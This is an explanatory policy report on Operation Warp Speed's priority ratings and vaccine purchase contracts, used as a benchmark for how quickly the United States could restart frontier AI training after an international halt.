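# Operation Warp Speed as a benchmark for rapid United States industrial mobilization and an AI restart

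## What Operation Warp Speed was and why it is compared with an AI restart

Operation Warp Speed was the United States government's program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines and treatments in 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it jointly. The first Americans outside a clinical trial got their shots on 14 December 2020, less than twelve months after scientists sequenced the virus. Since then, people who want the country to build something quickly have cited the program as a model, and some of them now want to build AI infrastructure.

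The comparison also has a narrower use in the debate over international agreements to stop training the most advanced AI systems. If such an agreement ended, either as planned or because someone broke it, U.S. officials would want to know how fast the country could resume training. Operation Warp Speed is an obvious recent example of the federal government pushing an industry to make something new quickly.

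### The program and its goals

*Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, dates the program from its public announcement on 15 May 2020. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) puts its creation in April.

Two cabinet members, Alex Azar at HHS and Mark Esper at Defense, oversaw the work. Below them, Moncef Slaoui, the former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, a four-star general, was chief operating officer. Most of the people doing the work already worked for federal agencies. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a fact sheet from that June, lists agencies including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an HHS office that funds drugs and vaccines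 for emergencies.

More than 100 vaccine candidates were in development around the world that spring. Officials picked fourteen, planned to narrow those to about seven, and eventually announced support for six. According to GAO, they wanted candidates with good early data that could enter large trials between July and November 2020, and whose makers could show they would reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They also chose candidates that used different platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that a company can adapt to a new virus. If one method failed, the others might still work.

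| Company | Platform | FDA authorization by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Messenger RNA | Yes |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Harmless carrier virus | Yes |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Harmless carrier virus | No |
| Novavax | Purified protein | No |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified protein | No |

GAO notes that only the protein platform had already been used in licensed vaccines. The program also put $38 million into a candidate from Merck and the nonprofit IAVI, which the developers dropped after a disappointing first trial.

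Sources give different versions of the program's goal. The day before the announcement, Fortune (2020) reported a target of 300 million doses by the end of 2020. The announcement, as quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, promised "substantial quantities" by January 2021. In June HHS wrote that it aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. The version that GAO later took from the HHS website was 300 million doses, with *initial* doses available by January 2021 and no date for the rest. The program met that last version's January date but fell far short of the June goal, since companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the total. Five of the six candidates required two doses per person, so 300 million doses of any of those five would vaccinate 150 million people.

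The program's reported cost depends on what is counted. Congress had directed almost $10 billion to it by June 2020, and GAO reports that the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion by 31 December. Bown gives a higher figure, $18 billion, for the year's contracts with the six developers.

### From research to injection

Bown divides the path to a usable vaccine into five steps, each with a large fixed cost of its own.

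1. Research. Scientists find a candidate and test it in cells and animals.
2. Development, which mostly means clinical trials. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 takes in dozens to hundreds of people. In Phase 3, for the Covid-19 vaccines, researchers gave tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and followed them for months.
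3. Drug substance. A plant makes the vaccine in bulk.
4. Fill-finish. Another plant, as a rule, puts the vaccine into vials and packages them.
5. Distribution, up to and including the injection.

The FDA has to approve a vaccine before it can be distributed, normally by licensing it. In a declared emergency, the agency can instead grant an emergency use authorization, which permits the temporary use of an unlicensed product. All three of the program's successful vaccines first reached the public this way.

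A company normally goes through these steps roughly in order. Two vaccine makers told GAO that this is partly for financial reasons, since later phases cost more and each phase helps show whether the next is worth paying for. Most vaccine trials fail, so a company that builds its factory before the Phase 3 results would usually waste the money. The program's central idea was to do steps 2, 3 and 4 at the same time and have the government bear much of the potential loss. HHS said this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk."

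Three mechanisms supported the overlap. Priority ratings, which the government can put on contracts under the Defense Production Act of 1950, required suppliers to fill vaccine orders before unrated ones. Advance purchase commitments were contracts to buy doses before the FDA had authorized the vaccine. At-risk manufacturing meant equipping plants and making doses while trials were still testing whether the vaccine worked.

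All three mechanisms act mainly on production and its financing. They don't make trial participants develop immunity sooner, and research on the leading vaccine candidates had begun before the program existed. The speed at which the vaccines arrived in 2020 therefore doesn't show how much these mechanisms contributed, which anyone who wants to reuse them for AI needs to know.

### What a halt to AI training would stop

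Training produces an AI model by running many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model for users, and it uses the same sort of chips. Here, frontier AI training capacity means everything needed to train a leading-edge model, including chips, networks, buildings, power, software and staff.

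No government has agreed to halt such training, so the possible terms have to come from proposals, of which there are now quite a few. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The same summer the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported that it advocates a temporary pause of frontier research by the United States and China.

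A halt generally means an agreed stop to frontier AI training, or a ceiling on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a stricter version, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24, so developers had already exceeded the proposed ceiling when the draft appeared.

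The draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If research were unrestricted, models would therefore keep improving under a fixed ceiling on computation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that consequence and would raise the ceiling in steps when agreed conditions are met.

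A restart depends most on the hardware that remains after the halt, and proposals differ widely on how much that would be. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, existing models keep running and owners may keep their chips, though any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be housed in a monitored facility. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which computing capacity keeps growing while capability research stops. A harsher halt could decommission the chips and the factories that make them. Much of the restart after a halt like the one in the Scher draft might consist of moving chips from inference back to training, while after the harsher halt the country would have to rebuild the industry.

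### Restart time and breakout time

Two durations are easy to confuse. Restart time runs from a decision to resume until a frontier training run begins. Breakout time runs from a decision to leave or break the halt until a system beyond its limits exists. The relation between them is simple:

breakout time = restart time + training time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs four months to get a suitable cluster working and three more to train the model. Its restart time is four months and its breakout time seven. If the country acts in secret and inspectors notice in month five, everyone else has two months left in which to respond. Breakout time is the quantity that other parties to an agreement care about, and industrial mobilization can shorten only the restart part of it. (Faster chips or better algorithms could shorten the training part too, but those are different policies.)

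The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a weapon. Scher and colleagues discuss the concern that breakout time is too short if AI chips continue to exist. If the chips and their supply chain had been decommissioned, they write, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They give no calculation for the decade, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, decommissioning would probably add more time than an emergency program could save.

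Finke estimates much shorter times by considering a country outside the agreement that already has the chips and is starting on the buildings. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center and about 4 months as the fastest completed build of a frontier facility. Finke therefore recommends that a country give 4 months' notice before withdrawing. These figures cover only construction, so a country that also lacked chips, a power supply, or people who remembered how to run a large cluster would need longer.

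Restart capacity can also change during a halt. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has stopped. Computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates, and reaching a rival's frozen frontier isn't quite the same as exceeding the limits of an agreement. Still, it is plausible that restarting would get faster as a halt goes on, at least if the halt lets the stock of chips grow.

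A short restart time insures the United States against a rival that cheats, but to the rival it also means that the United States could break out quickly itself.

### What the comparison has to establish

Most people who invoke Operation Warp Speed in connection with AI are not discussing a restart. Two proposals, for example, aim to speed up an industry that is already running. In its proposal for "special compute zones", IFP wrote that the data center projects it favored were achievable because the vaccine program had shown that federal effort can radically speed up new technology, citing a vaccine developed at more than ten times the normal pace. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls for the government to set definitions and benchmarks, fund ambitious research and coordinate computing power.

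The restart question is how fast Washington could reassemble the capacity for frontier AI training if an agreement had stopped it, and whether the 2020 vaccine program is evidence about that. To serve as a benchmark, the program needs a defined start, a defined finish, and a starting point similar to that of an AI restart.

How long Operation Warp Speed took depends on which events mark its start and finish. The count can start with the announcement in May 2020 or in January, when research on the vaccines began. Federal contracts fall between those dates. In February, HHS was paying Johnson & Johnson for early vaccine work by modifying a 2017 agreement. The finish could be the first authorization, the first injection or the 300-millionth dose. For AI, restart time is defined as the time from the decision to resume to the beginning of a frontier run, though "frontier" still needs a numerical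 threshold. Matching the best model from before the halt is easier than matching whatever a rival has built in the meantime.

Operation Warp Speed had a harder starting point than an AI restart in some ways and an easier one in others. Vaccine makers in 2020 had to find and refit plants for products that nobody had manufactured commercially, and Bown describes their supply chains as built from scratch. Moderna had never brought a product to market. But the vaccine makers were part of a large working pharmaceutical industry, with contract manufacturers, trained staff and some plants that the government had kept in reserve since 2012.

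*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, around fifty times what the vaccine program had obligated by the end of 2020, and calls the worldwide buildout "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history". Federal money on the scale of 2020 would add little to that. But a restart would begin from whatever was left after the halt, and if investors had moved on and suppliers had closed their production lines, today's spending would be a poor guide to what private companies could do on their own. AI engineers would have one advantage over the vaccine developers, because they would be repeating something that had worked before, while no messenger RNA vaccine had been licensed by May 2020.

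## How priority ratings moved vaccine orders to the front of the queue

In 2020, vaccine companies had to buy most of their inputs from suppliers that already had customers. Makers of other medicines used the same filters, bioreactor bags, glass vials and filling lines, and many had ordered first. A latecomer can normally only wait or offer more money, but a priority rating under Title I of the Defense Production Act let vaccine companies move ahead of these earlier orders.

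The Defense Department places 300,000 rated orders a year under Title I, according to an estimate cited by Bown. Health officials had far less practice. HHS had published its own rule for rated orders in the Federal Register (2015), but before the pandemic few drug companies, or even HHS officials, knew much about it.

### DO, DX and directives

DX-rated orders take precedence over DO-rated orders, which take precedence over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally.

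DX ratings are rare and need cabinet-level approval. In 2018 only 13 Defense Department programs had one, including the B-2 bomber and the Minuteman III missile. At HHS, the head of the preparedness office, ASPR, can now approve DO ratings, but only the secretary can authorize DX ratings, according to an ASPR guide. All six vaccine developers in Operation Warp Speed received DO ratings.

HHS can also issue a directive, an official order telling a particular company to do something or stop doing it. A directive takes precedence over every rated order. But the company can't pass it on to its suppliers unless the directive expressly allows that, which is why Bown considers directives harder to comply with than ratings. For example, a plant could be required to deliver by Friday but have no priority with the firm that makes its filters.

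Title I also includes a broader power called allocation. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) describes its three uses: making a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, diverting materials from one purpose to another, and capping the amount that goes to a given purpose. HHS can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market this way only if the secretary finds that the material is scarce and essential and the president approves the finding.

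### One order, from Washington to a vial maker

Moderna had no commercial manufacturing of its own and depended on other firms at every stage. On 11 August 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from the company under a contract that initially had no priority rating. An amendment of 8 September added a DO rating, and under the HHS rule each supplier had to give Moderna's orders priority from the day it received notice of the change.

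Moderna now had to use rated orders for whatever it needed to fill the government's order. Lonza, a contract manufacturer, made Moderna's drug substance in New Hampshire, and Catalent, another contract manufacturer, handled fill-finish in Indiana. A valid rated order to either firm had to include the rating, a signature, a statement that the order was for national defense, and a delivery date. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count as dates, because suppliers use the dates to decide whose work goes first.

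If Catalent's filling lines are fully booked with unrated work when the order arrives, it still has to accept. A supplier ordinarily gets 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but in 2020 an emergency order could shorten that to two days. Officials can now demand an answer within six hours, according to *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024) in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Catalent could refuse if Moderna wouldn't meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or if it didn't supply the service. If it couldn't meet the date, it would have to offer the earliest date it could meet, and it couldn't use existing unrated bookings as an excuse.

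Catalent has to reschedule other customers' unrated orders only when the rated order would otherwise be late. It must then move them even if those products are already being processed.

Catalent also needs vials, so it must put Moderna's DO rating on its order to the vial maker. The vial maker must then put the rating on its order for glass tubing, and so on down the chain. The same duty covers packaging, services, repair parts and operating supplies. Brian Durant, the Navy captain who led manufacturing for the program, said the team would, if necessary, trace a vaccine's needs to the maker of a custom screw for one machine in the plant. His account appears in *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, an article from DVIDS, the military's media service.

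### Where the rating stops

A company may not use its rating to get more than the government order requires, or to get it sooner than necessary. It also cannot use a rating to hire people, because the rule excludes employment contracts. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an April audit of the vaccine effort, reports that the Defense Department lent personnel to the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions when it was short of quality-control staff.

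A priority rating on vaccine doses doesn't automatically cover new production equipment or materials for expanding a plant. The company has to apply for authority to rate those purchases, and applications for production equipment go to the Commerce Department. Operation Warp Speed therefore worked with two sets of rules, the HHS rules for health products and an older set for industrial goods. According to DVIDS, it used the industrial rules to help expand capacity at firms such as Emergent, the glassmaker Corning, and Cytiva, which makes equipment and supplies for drug plants.

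The rule in the Federal Register sets no cap based on past sales for rated orders of ordinary commercial products. The practical limit is what the supplier can deliver by a given date. A two-year limit applies only to things that a supplier makes or acquires solely for its own use. If it has sold some of them in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the amount sold. Bown reads this limit as applying to rated orders generally, and uses it to argue that officials could not have forced Pfizer and Moderna to expand greatly in 2021. That conclusion probably holds on the narrower reading too, since a company that can't fill an order by the requested date only has to offer a later one.

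Willfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine is trivial for a drug company, so the threat of prison or an injunction presumably matters more. A company facing exceptional hardship can ask HHS for an exception, but it normally has to comply while it waits for an answer.

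Under the Act, a supplier that breaks an unrated contract to fill a rated one owes the other customer no damages. Without this protection, a contract manufacturer would have risked a criminal penalty if it refused the government's order and lawsuits from the customers whose work it postponed if it complied.

The HHS rule covers transactions in the United States, so it doesn't bind a foreign company selling abroad. Some of the specialized equipment came from Europe, but the program could still speed up its shipping. Paul Mango, a senior HHS official, later wrote that General Perna had used contracted military planes to collect equipment from France, Germany and Belgium, which took hours instead of the weeks needed by sea.

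### When everyone has a rating

Because all six developers had the same DO rating, none had priority over the others. If a supplier couldn't fill two DO orders on time, it had to put the one with the earlier required delivery date first. If the dates were the same, it had to start with the order it had received first. Companies that still couldn't resolve a conflict could ask the government for "special priorities assistance", and the government might then settle the dispute, find another supplier or speed up a delivery.

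Priority ratings had already conflicted in this way before the vaccine contracts. A second GAO audit, *COVID-19* (December 2021), describes a shortage of meltblown fabric, which is used in both ventilators and N95 respirators. More than 10 companies with priority ratings were trying to buy the fabric at the same time, so HHS officials worked with them to find other suppliers and other ways to make it.

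Officials did much the same for vaccine inputs. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, said in January 2021 that the company was talking almost daily with "colonels and majors" as well as with the drug companies, and that they had to make trade-offs. Bown doubts that this could have been very efficient. The officials rationing inputs didn't know which vaccines the FDA would authorize, since it made its decisions independently. Backing several candidates meant supplying the three developers that won no authorization in 2021, but Pfizer or Moderna might have turned those inputs into doses.

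### How many ratings there were

On 31 December 2020, DVIDS reported that vaccine developers, treatment makers such as Eli Lilly and Regeneron, and suppliers had received 18 priority ratings since August. For the period between March 2020 and September 2021, GAO later counted 17 ratings for vaccines and therapeutics and 20 for vaccine supplies, such as syringes, vials and manufacturing equipment.

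| Period | Vaccines and therapeutics | Vaccine supplies |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | 0 | 3 |
| July–September 2020 | 6 | 6 |
| October–December 2020 | 8 | 3 |
| January–March 2021 | 1 | 4 |
| April–June 2021 | 1 | 4 |
| July–September 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 20 |

GAO's figures add up to 26 by the end of 2020, so the two counts don't match. They start at different dates and may not define a rating in the same way. Both cover contracts and orders that agencies rated directly. Companies must then have passed far more purchase orders down their supply chains.

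The amount of time the ratings saved is harder to establish. In April 2021 the vaccine companies generally told GAO that the ratings had helped keep materials arriving without interruption, and most said that supply constraints were not holding up production that March. This testimony is useful, but it comes from the firms that benefited. There is no comparison group, and the government's records were poor. Until 2021 the federal procurement database had no field for priority ratings, and GAO complained that this made it harder to analyze whether the ratings worked.

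### Why Pfizer said no, and then asked

Pfizer is the nearest thing to a comparison, because it agreed in July 2020 to sell the government 100 million doses but refused to sign a rated contract.

One likely reason is that Pfizer didn't need help getting space in other companies' factories. It made the vaccine's DNA template in Missouri, turned it into messenger RNA in Massachusetts, and did the formulation and fill-finish in Michigan, all in its own plants. Those plants were already in use, so in May Pfizer had announced that it would spend $150 million to make room there and at a plant in Belgium, and that it would move more of its existing medicines to outside contractors, including Catalent and Lonza.

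Citeline's *Operation Warp Speed Angles For Greater Role In Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that Pfizer also preferred an arm's-length relationship with the government. The other five developers let federal officials into their plants, but Pfizer's contract did not provide for this. Officials therefore knew less about Pfizer's supply chain and had less legal power to help if something went wrong with it.

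Pfizer owned its factories but still had to buy raw materials from suppliers. Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson got priority ratings in September, and AstraZeneca got one in October. When Pfizer needed the same scarce input from the same supplier, its order could then fall behind theirs. Bown says this was "perhaps" the cause of Pfizer's trouble, but one would expect this effect from the rule.

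Pfizer asked for a rating that autumn and didn't get one, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the logistics news site FreightWaves. FreightWaves also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Pfizer cut its production targets in December, largely because raw materials were short. On 14 December Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, asked for the government's help on television. Unnamed sources told the *Times* that officials had concentrated on supplying companies that had taken federal research money, such as Moderna, according to a summary in the trade publication Fierce Pharma.

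The government used the request to bargain for more doses. According to Citeline, it offered help with supplies if Pfizer would commit to another 100 million doses by the second quarter of 2021. On 22 December the two sides signed a contract for 100 million more doses, with an option for another 400 million. The contract included a DO rating for raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies.

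Even this proved too narrow, and six weeks later, on 5 February 2021, the Biden administration extended Pfizer's rating to filling pumps and to filtration units that the vaccine passes through during manufacture. The aim was to relieve bottlenecks in both components, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Both look like production equipment, which needs separate approval under the HHS rule, and that may be why the December rating hadn't covered them.

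Pfizer's vaccine received its emergency use authorization on 11 December, eleven days before its contract had a priority rating. The first vaccine to reach the American public therefore got through its trials and into commercial production without one. By the end of February, plants in the United States had supplied 48 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 55 million of Moderna's. The comparison is loose because Pfizer was a very large company with its own factories and Moderna was a start-up, and an earlier rating might well have raised Pfizer's output. Still, it suggests that ratings affected how many doses arrived in early 2021 more than when the first dose arrived.

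Pfizer's case also shows that companies need priority ratings partly to keep rivals' rated orders from going ahead of their own. Pfizer could do without a rating in July, when none of its rivals had one.

### Who lost their place

Horizon Therapeutics is the best-documented example of a drug company that lost production slots to vaccine orders. Its product Tepezza was the only drug the FDA had approved for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020, Horizon announced that a government order to prioritize vaccine work had led to the cancellation of slots it had under contract at Catalent. Fierce Pharma could not establish at the time which vaccine the slots had gone to, because Catalent was working for both Moderna and Johnson & Johnson.

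About 2,000 patients were taking Tepezza in the third quarter of 2020. They may have gone without it for more than four months, according to *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. The drug returned in April 2021. By then, the FDA had allowed Horizon Therapeutics to make more vials in each manufacturing slot, according to the company's resupply announcement.

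Horizon was a public company with one conspicuous product, and it announced its lost slots in a press release. Other customers may have lost slots without announcing it. Bown notes that nobody knows how many contracts suppliers broke because of the Act.

In the spring of 2021, federal officials told GAO that the ratings were also beginning to crowd out producers of other life-saving medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's Janssen gave the same warning and added that firms might stockpile supplies they feared losing to a rated buyer. GAO did not quantify either effect.

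Officials also had to consider how a rating would affect industries outside medicine. Hospitals' liquid oxygen suppliers, for example, also served municipal water treatment plants and space launch sites. HHS eventually drew up a template for staff to assess these effects before approving a rating.

The loudest complaints came from abroad. Vaccine plants in Europe and India bought bags, filters and other inputs from American suppliers, but the program's lawyers held that companies could use a rating only for U.S. government orders. When inputs ran short, suppliers therefore filled foreign plants' orders last. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's main producer of the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the United States of an "export embargo". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also accused it of banning exports of vaccine ingredients.

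The United States did not ban exports, and Bown calls the accusation that it did factually incorrect. American companies did export supplies to Indian manufacturers, and plants that had missed their targets for other reasons could blame the ratings. But the legal difference may not have mattered much to a foreign buyer whose order kept slipping behind rated ones. U.S. officials knew little about what these plants needed. In March the officials began working with the European Commission, and in April with India, to send some scarce inputs abroad. On 4 June 2021 the government removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, the three developers without a U.S. authorization.

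Nobody has estimated how many doses were lost to the delays. The delays can't have severely reduced foreign production for long, since by the end of 2021 European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses and Indian plants 1.6 billion, compared with 1 billion in the United States.

### Did the price rule make the shortages worse?

The harms described so far come from taking supplies from one customer to give to another. Bown raises the possibility that the ratings also discouraged suppliers from making more.

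A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. In an ordinary shortage, buyers bid up the price, and the higher price pays for new capacity. A buyer with a rated order has no need to bid. Bown argues that suppliers had less reason to invest if they expected the ratings to last and thought the price too low.

Price matters especially when demand is temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new production line for bioreactor bags costs $50 million and makes 100,000 bags a year. The line adds $50 to the cost of each bag if demand lasts ten years, and $250 if it lasts two. A supplier that expects the pandemic to end soon will build the line only if it can charge much more in the meantime.

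Bown calls the price "fixed", but the rule only bans discrimination between rated and unrated buyers, so a supplier could raise prices for everybody. With vaccine makers around the world waiting for the same bags, many unrated buyers would presumably have paid more too. And for an input made to one company's design, there might be no comparable unrated order to set the limit. The rule could plausibly still have held prices down where suppliers had long-term contracts with regular customers or feared looking like profiteers, but Bown offers no data on input prices to show that it did.

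MilliporeSigma put about $70 million into doubling its capacity by the end of 2021, and FreightWaves reports that suppliers generally expanded with their own money. Pall, which makes filters and bioprocessing equipment, announced a $114 million expansion in January 2021. Prices were evidently high enough to justify these projects, although higher prices might have led to more projects or earlier ones.

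HHS officials, who were defending their own department's policy, gave GAO a different explanation for the shortages. They blamed unprecedented global demand, as manufacturers tried to make vaccine for more than 7 billion people with existing infrastructure. They said using the Act put U.S. contracts first but was "not the primary cause of shortages".

Even so, it was probably right about the main cause. If a supplier can make 100 filters and its customers want 200, they will be 100 short however it ranks their orders. Pfizer was also already short of materials in the autumn of 2020, within weeks of the first vaccine developers' ratings, which is too soon for those ratings to have discouraged much factory building. Bown also puts the jump in demand for specialized products first among the causes. One maker of bioreactor bags put its own lead time at 16 to 18 weeks, while customers reported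 waiting 10 to 12 months. AstraZeneca planned to use the same equipment in all 20 plants making its vaccine, which concentrated its orders on a few suppliers and added to the pressure on them.

The two explanations are compatible, since HHS was explaining why inputs ran short and Bown is asking why supply didn't grow faster afterwards. There is little evidence on the second question. The price rule may have slowed investment in 2021, but nobody has measured the effect, and the rule's wording gives some reason to think it was modest. Ratings could also have worsened shortages by encouraging the stockpiling that Janssen warned about, which adds to demand when inputs are already scarce.

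### Reordering the queue and adding to supply

A priority rating moves an order ahead of unrated orders, so how much it helps depends on how many of the supplier's other orders are unrated. For example, a supplier might make 100 filters a month and have unrated orders for all of them. If vaccine makers need 40, a rating gets them all 40 at once and leaves 60 for the other customers. If vaccine makers need 150, a rating gets them at most 100 that month. Every filter then goes to a rated order, and the only ways to shorten the queue are for the supplier to make more filters or for vaccine makers to need fewer.

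Respirators show the difference between prioritizing orders and funding more production. Federal agencies put priority ratings on orders for more than 800 million N95s, and those ratings determined who got them. Domestic production rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, and GAO attributes much of that growth to government-funded expansion projects and manufacturers' own investments. GAO also interviewed six companies that had received federal money to expand medical supply production. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they wouldn't have invested without it.

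The government tried to do both for vaccine inputs. In October 2020 it gave Cytiva a rated contract worth $32 million to expand its production of bioreactors, mixer bags and other supplies. Bown thinks this helped but was probably too little. Officials had little way of knowing where else to spend, because the product was so new that it wasn't yet clear the lipid nanoparticles that carry the RNA would run short.

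Ratings worked fastest where a plant already existed and was busy with work the government was willing to delay, as at Catalent. After a halt to AI training, ratings would help most if chip factories and equipment makers were still running for other customers. If those suppliers had closed their production lines, there would be no production for a rating to redirect.

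## How purchase contracts paid companies before a vaccine was proven

A priority rating helps only a company that is ready to place orders. In the spring of 2020, ordering equipment for large-scale production meant spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine that would probably fail. Federal contracts moved much of that risk to the government.

### The hold-up problem

A company also faces a risk if its vaccine works, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant for 100 million doses costs $400 million to build and that each dose then costs $1 to make. The company needs $5 a dose to break even. But once the plant is built, the $400 million is already spent, and any price above $1 is better than leaving the plant idle, so a government that is the main buyer can offer $2. A company that expects this will build too little or not build at all.

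A government's promise to pay a fair price isn't enough because, as Bown explains, the government has a reason to break it later. Vaccine makers had seen something similar as the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–10 faded, when some governments withdrew funding and left companies unable to recover their investments. A contract that sets the price before construction makes the promise enforceable.

Even a company that trusted the buyer would have built too little capacity. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), a paper by economists who advised governments during 2020, compares the social value of extra capacity with what companies could earn from it. Raising world capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) was worth about $1.75 trillion to society, but at $15 a dose it would have brought manufacturers only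 about $30 billion in revenue.

### Paying for costs or for results

Under push funding, the government pays a company's costs whether or not the vaccine works. Under pull funding, the government pays only for approved doses that the company delivers, so the company loses its own money if the vaccine fails.

Ahuja and colleagues show why pull funding can cost more than push funding. In their example, two companies can each build a $400 million plant for 100 million doses, but one has a 20% chance of success and the other 5%. Push funding for both plants costs $800 million. Under pull funding, leaving aside the cost of making the doses, the stronger company needs $20 a dose to break even on average and the weaker one needs $80. If the government can tell them apart, it can offer each its own price and still spend $800 million on average. If it can't, but wants both plants, it has to offer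 both companies $80 a dose. It then spends $2 billion on average, and the stronger company makes an average profit of $1.2 billion.

Pull funding has advantages too, because a company that recovers all its costs has little reason to keep them down or to drop a hopeless vaccine, and companies with no real prospects may apply for the money. In mid-2020 Ahuja and colleagues therefore suggested that governments pay about 85% of the cost of capacity up front and add a bonus for the first courses delivered after approval.

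Ahuja and colleagues would rely more on pull funding for a hard research problem, where a government can't easily judge whom to fund or what the work should cost. Such problems are the usual reason for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy from any company whose product meets a set standard. The cost of a vaccine plant is easier to estimate. In 2020 the United States negotiated separately with each company, and Ahuja and colleagues describe the deals as mainly push funding.

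### The contracts for the first 600 million doses

The government's awards for the first 600 million doses were worth an estimated $12.8 billion, including money for clinical trials and other development, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The six production awards, each for 100 million doses, add up to $8.75 billion.

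| Company | Production award | When the government paid | What it owed if it ended the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Nothing, if Pfizer stopped development over safety or efficacy |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Amount set under standard federal contract rules |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.0 billion | At milestones | Full price for finished doses, part of the price for unfinished ones |
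| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Payment for the share of work done, plus related charges |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | A negotiated sum for work done |
| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion | At milestones | A negotiated sum for work done |

Five companies could collect their milestone payments without an authorization. Only Pfizer had a pure pull contract, at $19.50 a dose. But its German partner, BioNTech, received €475 million in push funding from the European Union and the German government for manufacturing and late-stage trials of the vaccine.

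Dividing each award by 100 million doses gives between $10 and $19.50 a dose, but these prices are not comparable. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose per person, and the government had paid separately for much of the other companies' development. Moderna, for example, was already receiving $955 million to test its vaccine (Fortune, 2020). Including that money raises Moderna's figure to $24.80 a dose, according to BioCentury's *U.S. commits $2.5B total to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

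Pfizer's terms may have been the better deal for taxpayers. If the government had paid Moderna's full base price of $12.25 a dose regardless of the outcome, plus a $3 bonus if the vaccine succeeded, Pfizer's terms would have been cheaper on average unless the chance of success was above about 74%. In the summer of 2020, Ahuja and colleagues put no candidate's chance above 50%. The government could have ended Moderna's contract early, so the real threshold was probably lower. But while Pfizer could afford to wait for its money, Moderna had no products to sell, and officials told GAO that the milestone payments helped with Moderna's cash flow.

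### The Moderna contract in detail

The Moderna contract, signed for the government by the U.S. Army Contracting Command (2020), divides the 100 million doses into four lots of 15, 22, 30 and 33 million. Each lot has a line for the base price and another for a bonus that Moderna would earn if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine by 31 January 2021.

- Base price: 100 million × $12.25 = $1.225 billion
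- Bonus: 100 million × $3 = $300 million
- Total: $1.525 billion

GAO reports that the Defense Department obligated $1.2 billion, which matches the rounded base price. The Army put funding codes on the base-price lines but not on the bonus lines, evidently because it didn't yet owe that money. BioPharma-Reporter's *Moderna lands US COVID-19 vaccine contract worth up to $8bn* (2020) described the same split, with $1.2 billion paid initially and another $300 million if approval came by the end of January. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 18 December, so Moderna qualified for the bonus.

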